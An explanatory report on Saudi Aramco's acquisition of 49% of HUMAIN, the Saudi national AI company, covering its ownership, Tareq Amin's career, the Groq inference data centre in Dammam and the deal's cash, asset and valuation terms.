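# Saudi Aramco's AI ventures and its stake in HUMAIN, the national AI company

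## The companies, their owners and Tareq Amin's move to HUMAIN

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, owns 51% of HUMAIN, the national artificial intelligence company it launched in May 2025. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, owns the other 49%.

That split took effect on 1 November 2026, when PIF and Aramco announced that their deal had closed. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026) carried their joint statement. Aramco had ties to HUMAIN well before then, since HUMAIN's first chief executive, Tareq Amin, had earlier run Aramco's digital technology subsidiary. The subsidiary's later history makes it fairly clear that it was not part of HUMAIN in 2025, although at least one press report from that year treated it as such.

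### Aramco, PIF and the overlap between them

Aramco produced the equivalent of 12.9 million barrels of oil a day in 2025, including gas, and earned $93.4 billion in net income, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. At the end of that year, the Saudi government directly held 81.48% of Aramco's shares. The report lists another 16.00% under "Other", which includes shares held by PIF, Sanabil Investments and companies that PIF wholly owns. Public investors held 2.48%, including shares that employees received under a purchase plan. Aramco held the remaining 0.04% as treasury shares.

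PIF dates from 1971 and has estimated assets of about $900 billion. The Saudi government owns it, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the country's de facto ruler, chairs it. Much of its domestic work is founding companies in industries the government wants to build up. By its own count, it established 103 companies between 2017 and May 2025.

So PIF is a shareholder in Aramco as well as its partner in HUMAIN, and it indirectly owns part of Aramco's 49% stake. Multiplying each shareholder's holding in Aramco by 49% gives a rough estimate of its indirect share of HUMAIN. The table assumes that the December 2025 holdings have not changed and counts the whole "Other" line as PIF's.

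| Shareholder in Aramco | Share of Aramco | Implied indirect share of HUMAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi government, directly | 81.48% | 39.9% |
| PIF and its companies ("Other") | 16.00% | 7.8% |
| Public investors | 2.48% | 1.2% |
| Aramco's treasury | 0.04% | less than 0.1% |

PIF holds 51% of HUMAIN directly, and the additional 7.8% brings its economic interest to nearly 59%. Private investors hold a little over 1%, and the Saudi state holds almost all the rest, directly or indirectly. These figures measure claims on HUMAIN's value, while control depends on the direct holding. Abdel Azim (2026), in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, describes PIF's 51% as a controlling stake.

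Yasir Al-Rumayyan helps lead both shareholders, as governor of PIF and chairman of Aramco's board. The crown prince chairs PIF and has chaired HUMAIN since its launch.

Aramco launched the fourth company, Aramco Digital, in January 2023 as a wholly owned subsidiary to speed up the adoption of digital technology in Saudi Arabia and the wider region. Its early plans had more to do with telecoms than with AI. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin joins Aramco Digital as CEO* describes a preliminary agreement with Samsung on private 5G networks, which each serve a single industrial customer. Aramco Digital later moved into AI computing with the American chipmaker Groq. Coverage of its leadership names the chief executives but no chairman.

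### What HUMAIN sells

Most of HUMAIN's plans depend on compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers. During training, computers process huge quantities of text or other data and adjust these numbers a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the developer has to pay for it before the model earns any revenue.

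Inference comes after training, when chips run the finished model to answer users' requests. Each answer costs very little, but the cost recurs with every request, so a popular service can spend more on inference than on training. Different hardware can also suit each job. Groq's chips, for instance, are for inference.

A biography of Amin from the Milken Institute, an American think tank, lists four layers in HUMAIN's business: infrastructure, cloud, data and models, and applications. The infrastructure is the data centres and the machines in them, and the cloud business rents out their computing power over the internet. HUMAIN also develops its own models, with an emphasis on Arabic, and sells companies and public bodies software that uses AI models. A customer could in principle buy all four layers or only the infrastructure.

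Developers usually give the size of an AI data centre as the amount of electricity it can draw. In August 2025 Semafor's *PIF's AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity* put HUMAIN's plans at 1.9 gigawatts of new capacity by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034. Amin said then that HUMAIN had secured power for one 100-megawatt site, due in 2026, and was still negotiating over electricity for the rest. Abdel Azim reports that by November 2026 the target for 2030 was 3 gigawatts. If the two figures count the same thing, HUMAIN raised its 2030 goal by more than half in about fifteen months. Both figures are targets and don't measure what HUMAIN has built.

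### The launch on 12 May 2025

The crown prince announced HUMAIN on 12 May 2025, just before President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia with American technology executives. The timing was deliberate, or at least PIF's advisers made use of it. OMalia sent out PIF's press release on the day of the announcement, with a covering note that mentioned preparations for the visit (OMalia, 2025, *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse*).

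In the release, PIF described HUMAIN as a "unified operating company" that would invest in AI and run AI businesses. HUMAIN was to sell services, buy hardware and streamline the country's data centre projects. PIF also promised one of the world's most powerful Arabic language models, and named energy, healthcare, manufacturing and financial services as the industries HUMAIN would serve.

PIF's announcement did not disclose the size of the investment, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi Arabia Launches New AI Firm Ahead of Trump’s Visit* (2025). It did not name a chief executive either. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia creates future AI powerhouse called Humain* listed nine managers with Amin at the head, based on an answer from the AI assistant on HUMAIN's website. That is an odd source for a company's management, but other reports from the same week agree that Amin leads the company.

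### Was HUMAIN "Project Transcendence"?

Six months earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Saudi Arabia was planning a large state-backed AI venture under the name Project Transcendence. MEED's *Saudi Arabia plans $100bn AI and data entity* (2024), a summary of that report from 7 November 2024, puts the possible investment at $50 billion to $100 billion. The venture would put money into data centres and start-ups, bring talent to the kingdom and encourage foreign technology companies to invest there. It would be structured like Alat, a PIF-backed company meant to build up electronics manufacturing. Saudi officials were also discussing a national AI champion at least as big as G42, Abu Dhabi's AI company.

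All of this was a reported plan, and MEED had reason to be careful with it because a rumoured Saudi AI fund of up to $40 billion had not materialised at the Riyadh summit that September.

HUMAIN looks related to Project Transcendence, since it builds data centres, recruits widely and has the role of a national champion. Shapiro (2025), in *Saudi Arabia Launches Humain, New State AI Company Ahead of Trump Visit*, writes that HUMAIN "appears to have evolved" from the project. But the wording is tentative, and Shapiro, who wrote the article with help from ChatGPT, cites no document or official in support. PIF did not mention Project Transcendence in its launch release and attached no budget to HUMAIN. HUMAIN may be what the plan turned into, or one piece of it, but this evidence doesn't show either, and the $100 billion linked to the plan should not be counted as HUMAIN's funding.

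### Tareq Amin, from Rakuten to HUMAIN

Amin is a Jordanian-American technologist who became known for his work in mobile networks. According to his Milken Institute biography, he worked in network planning at T-Mobile, was a vice president at the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, and then was in charge of technology development and automation at Reliance Jio, the Indian mobile operator.

Tareq Amin joined Rakuten Mobile, a new Japanese operator, in 2018 as chief technology officer for its launch. In August 2021 he also became chief executive of Rakuten Symphony, which sells the network technology behind Rakuten Mobile to other operators, according to The Mobile Network's *Tareq Amin out at Rakuten Mobile and Symphony* (2023). He became chief executive of Rakuten Mobile in 2022. Rakuten Mobile (2023) announced a new management team on 7 August 2023 and said Amin left that day, without giving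 a reason.

Two months later Amin wrote on X that his next job would be in Saudi Arabia, but he did not name the employer. Fierce Network's *UPDATED: Ex-Rakuten boss Tareq Amin fetches up in Saudi* reported the post on 16 October 2023. Amin told TelecomTV through LinkedIn that he was joining Aramco Digital as chief executive. The subsidiary was then about nine months old.

When Amin left Aramco Digital is less certain. Shapiro puts the resignation in December 2024, five months before HUMAIN's launch, but gives no source for the date. The other evidence is consistent with December but does not confirm it. During launch week, Converge Digest's *Saudi Arabia launches HUMAIN to spearhead global AI infrastructure* called Amin the "former CEO" of Aramco Digital, which shows only that he had left by then. The Milken Institute biography dates his appointment at HUMAIN to May 2025 and gives no end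 date for his previous job.

Amin most likely resigned before the launch. The December date comes from a single secondary report, and no account from Aramco or Amin is available to check it. If the date is right, he may have spent the following months preparing HUMAIN before PIF announced it. This is an inference, but it would fit with the company having a working website, a chatbot and a full set of managers on its first day.

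After Amin left, Nabil Al-Nuaim took over as chief executive of Aramco Digital. Artefact's *Nabil Al Nuaim*, an undated speaker profile, calls the appointment recent and describes him as the founding leader behind the subsidiary's launch in 2023 and a former senior vice president for digital and information technology at Aramco. People Matters' *Aramco Digital Appoints Dr. Ashraf AlTahini as CEO succeeding Nabil Al-Nuaim* reports that AlTahini replaced him in 2026. AlTahini had been a board member and business president at Aramco Digital, and before that had run a digital centre for Aramco's oil and gas production.

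The job went to an outsider from telecoms, then to two people from within Aramco. When Aramco Digital announced AlTahini's appointment, it spoke of a next phase of growth in industrial AI, the use of AI in places such as plants and oil fields. This suggests that it had not already been absorbed into another company.

### Three meanings of "consolidation"

Reports on HUMAIN often say that it consolidated Saudi Arabia's AI efforts. Converge Digest used the word at the launch. Semafor went further in August 2025 and wrote that HUMAIN was formed by acquiring and merging existing businesses, including Aramco Digital and the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI), which PIF had set up in 2021. Such statements could refer to any of three different events.

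HUMAIN hired many people from other organisations. According to Shapiro, who cites LinkedIn updates and insiders, it took staff from Aramco Digital, the government's data and AI authority, and Tonomus, the technology arm of the planned city of Neom. These hires brought skills and contacts, but not their former employers' buildings, contracts or equipment.

**Assets are transferred** when a data centre, a contract or an entire subsidiary passes from one company to another. SCAI is the example from 2025. People Matters' *George Nazi steps down as CEO of SCAI* describes its transition into HUMAIN, and Nazi appeared among HUMAIN's managers at the launch.

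A **change of ownership** alters who holds shares in HUMAIN, and so who is entitled to its profits and has a say in its decisions. If an investor pays for shares in cash, the data centres keep the same owners. An investor can also pay with assets (a contribution in kind), so that one deal changes the ownership of both the shares and the assets.

Semafor's account is right about SCAI but wrong about Aramco Digital. In October 2025, two months after that article, PIF (2025) announced that Aramco would acquire a significant minority stake in HUMAIN under a non-binding term sheet. Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN* reported that Aramco planned to bring in Aramco Digital among other assets, with the details still to be agreed, so HUMAIN is unlikely to have already acquired the subsidiary. In its annual report for 2025, Aramco still described the purchase of a stake as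 a plan.

Amin's appointment at HUMAIN was only a change of employer. Aramco Digital stayed with Aramco and found a new chief executive. Aramco did not become a shareholder in HUMAIN until almost eighteen months after HUMAIN's launch.

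## Aramco's computing assets and who held them after HUMAIN's launch

When PIF launched HUMAIN in May 2025, Aramco had two sources of AI computing power. Aramco Digital had set up a data centre with Groq in Dammam, on the Gulf coast, to sell inference to customers in many countries. Aramco also had its own machines, which served its oil and gas business. Most of the confusion over what HUMAIN took over in 2025 concerns the Dammam data centre, because HUMAIN was soon selling services that ran on Groq's chips.

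### The Groq data centre in Dammam

Groq calls its inference chip a language processing unit (LPU). An LPU stores a model's weights in memory on the chip, whereas most AI chips fetch them from separate memory. This lets it produce text quickly. But each LPU holds so little that a large model has to run across hundreds of them, so 19,000 LPUs are not comparable with 19,000 Nvidia chips.

Aramco Digital and Groq announced the data centre in September 2024, at an AI summit in Riyadh. They planned for it to process 5.28 million tokens per second by the end of that year and 53 million by 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *Aramco Digital, Groq Partner to build world's largest AI Inferencing Data Center* (2024). Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model takes in and produces. The Decoder's *Oil giant builds world's largest AI inference center in Saudi Arabia* reported that the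 centre would start with 19,000 chips, called LPUs, and possibly expand to 200,000.

The two sets of figures are consistent. At 5.28 million tokens per second, 19,000 LPUs average about 278 each, and at that rate 53 million tokens per second would require about 191,000 chips. The partners therefore apparently meant to reach the 2025 target by installing ten times as many LPUs rather than waiting for faster ones.

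Groq had the first cluster running in December 2024. eeNews Europe reports that it had the planned 19,000 LPUs, and that Groq had run Llama 2 70B, a mid-sized open model, at over 300 tokens per second per user. At that speed, 5.28 million tokens per second would serve about 17,600 users at once. This is a rough estimate because speed depends heavily on the model.

In February 2025 the site began serving customers through GroqCloud, Groq's service for renting its chips over the internet. Mark Heaps, a Groq executive, told the trade publication DCD in November 2024 that the site was "all dedicated to inference, no training whatsoever". It could run models including ALLaM, the Saudi government's Arabic model.

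The targets later rose to 25 million tokens per second by the end of March 2025 and eventually a billion, according to Middle East AI News' *Groq seeks $500 million to fulfil Saudi orders*. The table converts each target into LPUs at the September 2024 rate of 278 tokens per second per LPU. Newer chips or smaller models would reduce the number of LPUs needed.

| Target date | Tokens per second | LPUs needed at the 2024 rate |
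|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 5.28 million | 19,000 |
| End of March 2025 | 25 million | 90,000 |
| 2025 | 53 million | 191,000 |
| No date | 1 billion | 3.6 million |

The site probably did not come close to the later targets in 2025. In October, Middle East AI News still described it as a 19,000-LPU data centre. In September, Jonathan Ross, Groq's founder and then its chief executive, declined to give the company's total capacity, according to Gulf News' *Groq, AI chip startup, raises $750 million at $6.9 billion valuation*.

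### Who was to pay the $1.5 billion

A $1.5 billion deal announced on 10 February 2025 at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh, was supposed to fund a larger site. The Saudi communications ministry (MCIT) has described this deal in two ways. Its *Saudi Arabia Solidifies Its Position as a Regional and Global Hub* (2025), published that month, describes a joint investment by Groq and Aramco Digital. By September, MCIT's *Saudi Arabia’s Intelligent Era* (2025) called it "Groq's $1.5 billion commitment" and listed it with money that Microsoft and Salesforce were bringing into the country.

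Groq describes the money as going the other way. *Saudi Arabia Announces $1.5 Billion Expansion to Fuel AI-powered Economy* (Groq, 2025) describes a commitment from the Kingdom to Groq for "expanded delivery" of its inference infrastructure. Groq also told Reuters that it would receive the funds during 2025 to expand Dammam (Sophia and Nellis, 2025, *AI chip startup Groq secures $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia*). Groq is unlikely to be mistaken about whether it was receiving the money, so the ministry's September wording is wrong, or at best very loose.

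The evidence suggests that Saudi Arabia was buying Groq's services rather than a share of the company, although several outlets called the deal an investment, which could mean either. Middle East AI News, citing The Information's anonymous sources, reported in July 2025 that Groq expected about $500 million in revenue that year from its Saudi data centre business. Payments for new shares would not count as revenue. Groq was also trying to raise $300 million to $500 million to fulfil its Saudi contracts, which makes sense for a supplier that has to pay for equipment before its customer pays for the finished service.

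At Groq's August 2024 valuation of $2.8 billion, an investor buying $1.5 billion of new shares would have received more than a third of the company. Middle East AI News listed Groq's backers five months after the deal and included no Saudi investor.

Aramco Digital was most likely the payer. Groq named only the Kingdom, but Middle East AI News attributes the commitment to Aramco Digital, and the ministry's first announcement named the subsidiary together with Groq. Heaps had said that Aramco Digital and Saudi Arabia were funding the original site. At LEAP, Ross appeared with Aramco's chief technology officer and Tareq Amin, whom Groq listed without a job title.

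Aramco launched its digital subsidiary in 2023 with a plan to invest $1.9 billion over three years, according to the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah's *أرامكو تدخل "هيوماين" بخبرة سبقت طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The Groq deal alone would have used almost 80% of that, so Aramco or the government may have meant to put in more money.

How much Groq received is unknown. Peddie, in *YANK Groq yanks forecast*, calls the deal a supply contract and reports that delays to it had hurt Groq's revenue forecasts. The $500 million that Groq expected in 2025 was only a third of the commitment. The $1.5 billion is therefore best read as the amount promised, not the value of what is installed in Dammam.

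### Aramco's own computers

In its annual report for 2025, Aramco put its AI computing capacity at over 570 petaFLOPs, ten times the previous year's figure. One petaFLOP is a million billion calculations per second. Middle East AI News' *Aramco income hits $105B as AI & tech delivers $5.3B in value* specifies that the figure refers to dense half-precision calculations. Half-precision calculations store each number in 16 bits, and a dense rating does not assume that the chip can skip some of the zeros. Chipmakers often advertise much higher speeds by using fewer bits or assuming such shortcuts, so speeds are comparable only when they are measured the same way.

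On this measure, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips runs at about 2.5 petaFLOPs, so Aramco's entire capacity of 570 petaFLOPs was equal to roughly 230 GB300s. Aramco may well own more chips than that, since older models are slower. HUMAIN's first announced order from Nvidia, in May 2025, was for 18,000 GB300s, which would supply about 45,000 petaFLOPs. If Aramco had handed over all its own AI computers, it would have added only a little over 1% to the capacity HUMAIN had ordered, though an order is not the same as a working data centre.

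Aramco's figure almost certainly leaves out the Groq cluster. The passage in the annual report that gives the figure does not mention Groq. That omission is not conclusive, but the timing is stronger evidence. The cluster's 19,000 LPUs were already running in December 2024, when Aramco's capacity was about 57 petaFLOPs. If that total had included them, each LPU could have supplied at most 0.003 petaFLOPs, less than 1/800 of a GB300's capacity, which is implausibly low for chips in the region's largest inference cluster.

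Aramco also publishes its own estimate of its technology's value to the business, which it calls "technology realised value". The estimate, which a third party checks, covers all the technology the company developed and put to use, and totalled $11.3 billion for 2023 to 2025. AI accounted for $2.6 billion of the $5.3 billion reported for 2025. Al-Eqtisadiah's figures in riyals imply about $1.8 billion from AI in 2024, which brings the two-year total for AI to around $4.4 billion, well under half of the three-year total for all technology.

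According to Al-Eqtisadiah, Aramco calculates the $11.3 billion by adding up lower operating costs, avoided capital spending and extra revenue. At the Fadhili gas plant, for example, it tested an AI system that learns by trial and error to control gas processing. Between October 2024 and April 2025, the system cut energy use by about 5% and the use of purification materials and steam by 10% to 15%, and the plant then adopted it permanently. Such savings are real, but the total is not profit because avoided spending never appears as income. The total also doesn't measure the value of Aramco's computers or software, so it can't be used to price what Aramco brought to HUMAIN.

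Aramco's venture funds had also invested in AI companies, including the South Korean chip designer Rebellions, the Chinese model developer Zhipu AI and the American computing provider Together AI. Al-Eqtisadiah points out that these investments do not automatically give HUMAIN the right to use the companies' technology.

### HUMAIN's use of Groq's chips

HUMAIN worked with Groq almost from its first day. In May 2025, Groq announced that it was an official inference provider for HUMAIN and set up a page for the partnership on HUMAIN's website. In early August, the two companies offered OpenAI's new open models, which anyone can download and run. HUMAIN Chat, the Arabic and English chatbot that HUMAIN launched later that month, ran on Groq's service.

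By then, readers could easily take Dammam for a HUMAIN site. Semafor reported after an interview with Amin that HUMAIN and Groq "host" what they call the world's largest AI inference hub, with users in more than 130 countries. Only about 1% of HUMAIN's customers for AI processing were in Saudi Arabia. The hub was presumably the data centre that Groq had built with Aramco Digital, since both had the same location, purpose and claim to be the largest. According to the same article, HUMAIN had absorbed Aramco Digital.

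But a company can sell a service without owning the machines behind it. Ross told Bloomberg in September 2025 that Groq powered some of HUMAIN's services, and the resulting article, which Gulf News carried, describes Groq as operating the data centres. When the two companies released the OpenAI models, Groq also referred to its own worldwide network of data centres. This fits with HUMAIN being a customer or reseller of Groq, but it would look much the same from outside if HUMAIN had taken over Aramco Digital's contract, so HUMAIN's advertising is not enough to establish who owned what.

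It is unclear whether Aramco owned the LPUs. Groq calls the Dammam data centre its own, while Middle East AI News lists it among Aramco's AI assets. Aramco Digital may have bought the chips and left Groq to run them, in which case Aramco could transfer the hardware to HUMAIN. Or it may have paid for capacity on chips that Groq still owned, in which case Aramco could transfer only its rights under the contract. The companies have not published the terms.

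### Aramco Digital and SCAI

Semafor is more or less the only source for the claim of a merger. Earlier that month, on 8 August, Semafor's *HUMAIN deploys OpenAI’s new models with Groq* (2025) reported that HUMAIN "aims to consolidate" Saudi Arabia's AI bets. PIF (2025) had also used the future tense at the launch. Semafor could easily have reported a plan to combine businesses as a completed merger, though it may have had information from Amin that it did not attribute.

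Aramco Digital kept its own chief executives after Amin left, but on its own this is fairly weak evidence that its ownership didn't change, since a subsidiary can keep its management under a new owner. People Matters' report on the 2026 handover makes the evidence a little stronger, because neither the company's statement nor the remarks of the new chief executive, Ashraf AlTahini, mentioned HUMAIN. AlTahini spoke of industrial platforms and connectivity, which suggests that the business has its own plans.

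The October 2025 term sheet is much better evidence. In their joint announcement of it, PIF and Aramco (2025) described a plan to combine their AI programmes and work through HUMAIN. They wrote that both "would contribute AI assets, capabilities and talent", so Aramco's assets had not yet moved.

Aramco Digital could still have made a smaller transfer to HUMAIN in mid-2025, of some customers or part of the Groq contract, without announcing it. That would help explain why HUMAIN presented the inference hub as partly its own, but there is no direct evidence for it.

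SCAI's transfer, by contrast, was public. Wamda (2025) reported in its coverage of the term sheet that SCAI had moved to HUMAIN earlier that year.

Moving SCAI was also simpler than moving Aramco Digital. PIF owned all of SCAI and had founded HUMAIN, so it could shift one company under the other without negotiating with anyone outside the fund. Aramco Digital belonged to Aramco, which had public shareholders. If Aramco had given the subsidiary to HUMAIN before it held any HUMAIN shares, those shareholders would have lost an asset and received nothing for it. Aramco needed a deal first, and it did not complete one until November 2026. Abdel Azim reports that Aramco's contribution included AI, computing and digital assets.

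### Dammam after Groq's deal with Nvidia

In December 2025, between the term sheet and the closing, Groq licensed its inference technology to Nvidia. The licence was non-exclusive, so Groq could keep using the technology and license it to others. Groq said it would remain independent and that GroqCloud would continue without interruption. The announced terms did not give Nvidia the Dammam site or Groq's contract with Aramco Digital.

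Groq did lose much of its leadership in the deal. Ross, who had announced the $1.5 billion commitment in Riyadh, went to Nvidia with Groq's president and other staff. A few weeks later, Groq was looking for a buyer for GroqCloud, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Groq Is Said to Reach Out to Potential Bidders for Cloud Unit* (2026). A sale could have put a new operator in charge of Dammam while Aramco and PIF were still negotiating over HUMAIN.

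Groq kept the business and made it the centre of its strategy. In June it raised $650 million to expand its cloud service (Groq, 2026). It also planned to fit its existing data centres with newer equipment, including an Nvidia system based partly on Groq's own technology. It raised another $350 million in August at a valuation of $3.5 billion, about half its valuation before the Nvidia deal. Groq said in its August announcement that its whole network had a capacity of 54 megawatts, just over half the 100 megawatts planned for a single HUMAIN site.

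Groq listed the Middle East among its regions in both announcements, so Dammam was probably still running in the summer of 2026. However, Groq reported 13 data centres in both September 2025 and June 2026, although the second count also included the Asia-Pacific region. Unless it changed how it counts, Groq must have closed or given up at least one older site, and it did not name Dammam among those it kept.

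## How Aramco acquired 49% of HUMAIN

Aramco's purchase of its HUMAIN stake took a year and four days, from a non-binding term sheet on 28 October 2025 to the closing on 1 November 2026. For at least part of that time, neither Aramco nor PIF was obliged to complete the deal. Their joint statement at the closing gives the size of the stake and the cash Aramco is paying in 2026, but not the value of the assets that come with the cash, so the full price can only be guessed.

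### The term sheet of October 2025

A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers write the contracts. This one was non-binding, so either side could have walked away or asked for different terms. Non-binding term sheets often include a few binding clauses about the negotiations, such as confidentiality, but these would not have obliged Aramco to buy anything.

PIF said it would keep the majority and described the proposed holding only as a "significant minority stake", without giving a percentage. The contributions it listed did not include cash, which later became the only contribution with a published value.

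Before Aramco could own any shares, the deal still needed definitive agreements and regulatory approvals, according to Wamda. Definitive agreements are binding contracts, which in a deal like this would normally include a subscription agreement and a shareholders' agreement. The first sets how many shares the investor receives and what it gives in return, and the second covers matters such as board seats and vetoes. Even after signing, the parties usually have to wait for regulators, and a refusal can still end the deal.

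The National's *Aramco to take minority stake in Saudi AI startup Humain* (2025) called the term sheet non-binding in its first sentence. Other descriptions were looser. In the title of the announcement's copy on Zawya, a business news site, PIF and Aramco "agree" for Aramco to acquire the stake. Wamda's summary began with what Aramco "will acquire" under "the agreement" and gave the conditions only at the end. After the deal closed, Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) still described it as "formalising an agreement first announced in October 2025".

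A reader could easily conclude from this that Aramco had bought the stake in 2025. They would then think that Aramco was a part-owner for a year in which it held no shares, and that HUMAIN had Aramco's computers and staff before it had any right to them. The mistaken merger report of August 2025 already gives one wrong transfer date for the same assets, and this would add a second.

### From plan to closing

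When it published its third-quarter results in November 2025, Aramco (2025) referred to "our plan to acquire a significant minority stake in HUMAIN". Aramco still described the purchase as a plan in its annual report, published in March 2026.

PIF and Aramco therefore probably signed the binding contracts between March and November 2026, though they could have signed earlier, since a company can go on calling a purchase a plan after it has signed. Their closing statement gave no signing date and did not list the approvals they had obtained. They may have signed and closed on the same day if the approvals were already in place. It is therefore unclear when Aramco became obliged to buy, and the closing is the only firm date for the change of ownership.

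The closing announcement, carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, gives no separate legal date for the transfer, so the shares could have changed hands slightly earlier, but nothing suggests a long gap. Aramco included the acquisition in its third-quarter results two days after the announcement, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Aramco's adjusted net income up 9 pct in Q3* (2026).

| | Term sheet, October 2025 | Closing, November 2026 |
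|---|---|---|
| Aramco's stake | "Significant minority" | 49% |
| PIF's stake | Majority | 51% |
| Cash from Aramco | Not among the listed contributions | About SAR 9.9 billion ($2.6 billion) in 2026 |
| Assets from Aramco | AI assets, not itemised | AI, compute and digital assets, not itemised |
| Holder of the stake | Aramco | A wholly owned Aramco subsidiary |
| Obligation to complete | None | Deal completed |

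Aramco's 49% is the largest whole-percentage stake it could have bought while leaving PIF with a majority. PIF holds the other 51%, so HUMAIN has no third shareholder.

### Where the cash goes

The full statement, which Abdel Azim reproduces, refers to "cash contributions in 2026 from Aramco to HUMAIN". The words "to HUMAIN" matter because an investor can either buy existing shares from a company's current owner, who keeps the money, or buy new shares from the company, which keeps the money itself.

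HUMAIN is receiving this cash, and PIF and Aramco mentioned no payment to PIF, so Aramco most likely got new shares. Suppose HUMAIN had 51 shares, all owned by PIF, and issued 49 more to Aramco. PIF would then own 51% without having sold any shares, and HUMAIN would have $2.6 billion to spend on data centres or anything else.

The timing of the payments is less clear. The statement refers to contributions in 2026, but the deal closed with only two months of the year left. Aramco may be paying the whole amount in those two months, or it may have advanced some of it earlier, perhaps as a loan that later counted towards the shares. The $2.6 billion could equally be the full cash contribution or the first instalment of a commitment that continues in 2027 and beyond.

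Aramco can afford the SAR 9.9 billion payment to HUMAIN either way. The payment is $2.64 billion at the riyal's fixed rate of 3.75 to the dollar. Xinhua reports that Aramco's free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and investing in it, was $28.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Aramco generates enough to cover the payment in less than nine days.

Aramco acquired its stake for $2.6 billion in cash plus assets in kind, which could be worth anywhere from very little to more than the cash. Arab News left out these assets when it summarised the deal as a "$2.6 billion acquisition".

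### Terms missing from the closing statement

PIF and Aramco did not itemise the "AI, compute, and digital assets". Compute presumably means chips, data centres or rights to use them. "Digital assets" more likely refers to software, data or whole digital businesses than to cryptocurrency, which the term often means in finance. Al-Eqtisadiah's news report *"أرامكو" تكمل الاستحواذ على 49% من "هيوماين" بضخ 9.9 مليار ريال* (2026) referred to assets in "digital technologies", which would suit software. A separate analysis in the newspaper used a phrase closer to "digital business", which would suit a subsidiary such as Aramco Digital. Both are probably paraphrases of the same announcement, so the difference in wording is weak evidence of what the assets are.

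The statement therefore does not show whether HUMAIN now owns Aramco Digital or the Groq cluster in Dammam. The newsletter Middle East AI News counted both among Aramco's AI assets in October 2025, but that was its own description, and the two sides had not yet agreed on what to transfer. For the Dammam cluster, Aramco may have had only a contract to transfer.

PIF and Aramco did not name the subsidiary that holds the 49% either. Large companies often hold investments through a separate legal entity to keep liabilities apart and make the stake easier to sell. Aramco owns all of the subsidiary, so its economic interest in HUMAIN is still 49%. But the name would help show what happened to Aramco Digital, which was itself a wholly owned subsidiary. If Aramco Digital holds the shares, HUMAIN cannot have taken it over in the same deal, but if another company holds them, Aramco Digital may be one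 of the assets that moved to HUMAIN.

It is similarly unclear whether Aramco's stakes in other AI companies moved to HUMAIN. When the deal closed, Yazeed Al-Humied, a deputy governor of PIF, spoke of bringing together the two owners' "AI portfolio of investments" under HUMAIN. Taken literally, that would include the holdings of Aramco's venture funds, one of which put $15 million into the chip designer Rebellions in 2024. But Al-Eqtisadiah's Arabic version of the remark mentions only the owners' AI assets. The English phrase is too vague to show that the venture stakes were transferred.

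PIF gave no details of its own contribution either. Whether it added anything at the closing, beyond SCAI the year before, is unclear.

With 51% of the votes, PIF can normally decide any matter that needs a simple majority. Companies often require a larger majority, such as two-thirds or three-quarters, to change their articles or issue new shares. If HUMAIN has such a rule, Aramco can block those decisions with its 49%. A shareholders' agreement could give Aramco further vetoes, for instance over the budget or the choice of chief executive.

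The closing statement doesn't mention board seats or vetoes. Al-Eqtisadiah cites it as saying that both owners will oversee HUMAIN's growth plans, but the English text has no such sentence. Aramco very likely has some directors on the board, since few investors would put in billions of dollars without any. The number of directors it has and the decisions they can block would be a better measure of its influence than its 49% stake.

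Aramco also did not say in the statement how it would account for the stake. Under international accounting rules, an owner of 20% or more of a company's votes is presumed to have significant influence over it and must generally use the equity method. Aramco would record the stake as a single item, then add its 49% share of HUMAIN's profits or subtract its share of the losses. If HUMAIN lost $1 billion in a year, Aramco would report a $490 million loss from it. Aramco's totals would not include HUMAIN's revenue or debts. Aramco would normally use the same method if it and PIF had agreed to control HUMAIN jointly.

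The third-quarter figures do not reflect the deal because they cover the period to 30 September, a month before it closed. *Aramco’s Q3 profit jumps 34.5% to $36.3bn* (Al-Kinani, 2026) reports that the gain that helped lift quarterly profit came from Aramco's sale of its stake in PRefChem, a Malaysian refining venture. An interim report can describe a later deal in a note, but the accounts for the whole of 2026 will be the first to include the HUMAIN stake on the balance sheet. They may also show whether HUMAIN owns all of Aramco Digital. If it does, Aramco should no longer count Aramco Digital as a subsidiary.

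### What the deal implies about HUMAIN's value

The implied value of a company is the price an investor pays for part of it divided by the fraction bought. For example, an investor who pays $10 million for 10% of a company values the whole at $100 million. When the shares are newly issued, this value includes the money the investor paid.

Suppose Aramco received only new shares, paid $2.64 billion in cash and contributed assets worth V billion dollars. HUMAIN's implied value after the deal, in billions of dollars, is then:

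(2.64 + V) / 0.49

Each additional $1 billion of assets raises the result by about $2.04 billion. The last column of the table shows what PIF's 51% would be worth at the same price. That value covers everything HUMAIN had before the deal and anything PIF added at closing.

| Assumed value of Aramco's assets (V) | Implied value of HUMAIN | Implied value of PIF's 51% |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5.4 billion | $2.7 billion |
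| $0.5 billion | $6.4 billion | $3.3 billion |
| $1.5 billion | $8.4 billion | $4.3 billion |
| $3 billion | $11.5 billion | $5.9 billion |

None of these is an estimate of V. The $1.5 billion row uses the amount promised for Groq's expansion in February 2025, which is a familiar figure but was never a valuation of the equipment. If HUMAIN took over a contract under which it still had to make payments, that debt would reduce V. Groq's licence to Nvidia may also have changed the value of the Dammam site.

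The valuation in the first row is based on $2.6 billion being the whole price. It is probably too low, since Aramco would probably not have listed three kinds of assets if they were worth nothing. If the assets are worth more than any debts attached to them, this valuation is close to a minimum.

Later payments could raise the implied valuation substantially. If Aramco had also promised another $2.64 billion for the same 49%, the first row would double to $10.8 billion, or slightly less after allowing for the delay. The calculation would also have to include any undisclosed payment to PIF for existing shares. A valuation of $20 billion would require about $7.2 billion from Aramco in assets and further payments, on top of the cash for 2026.

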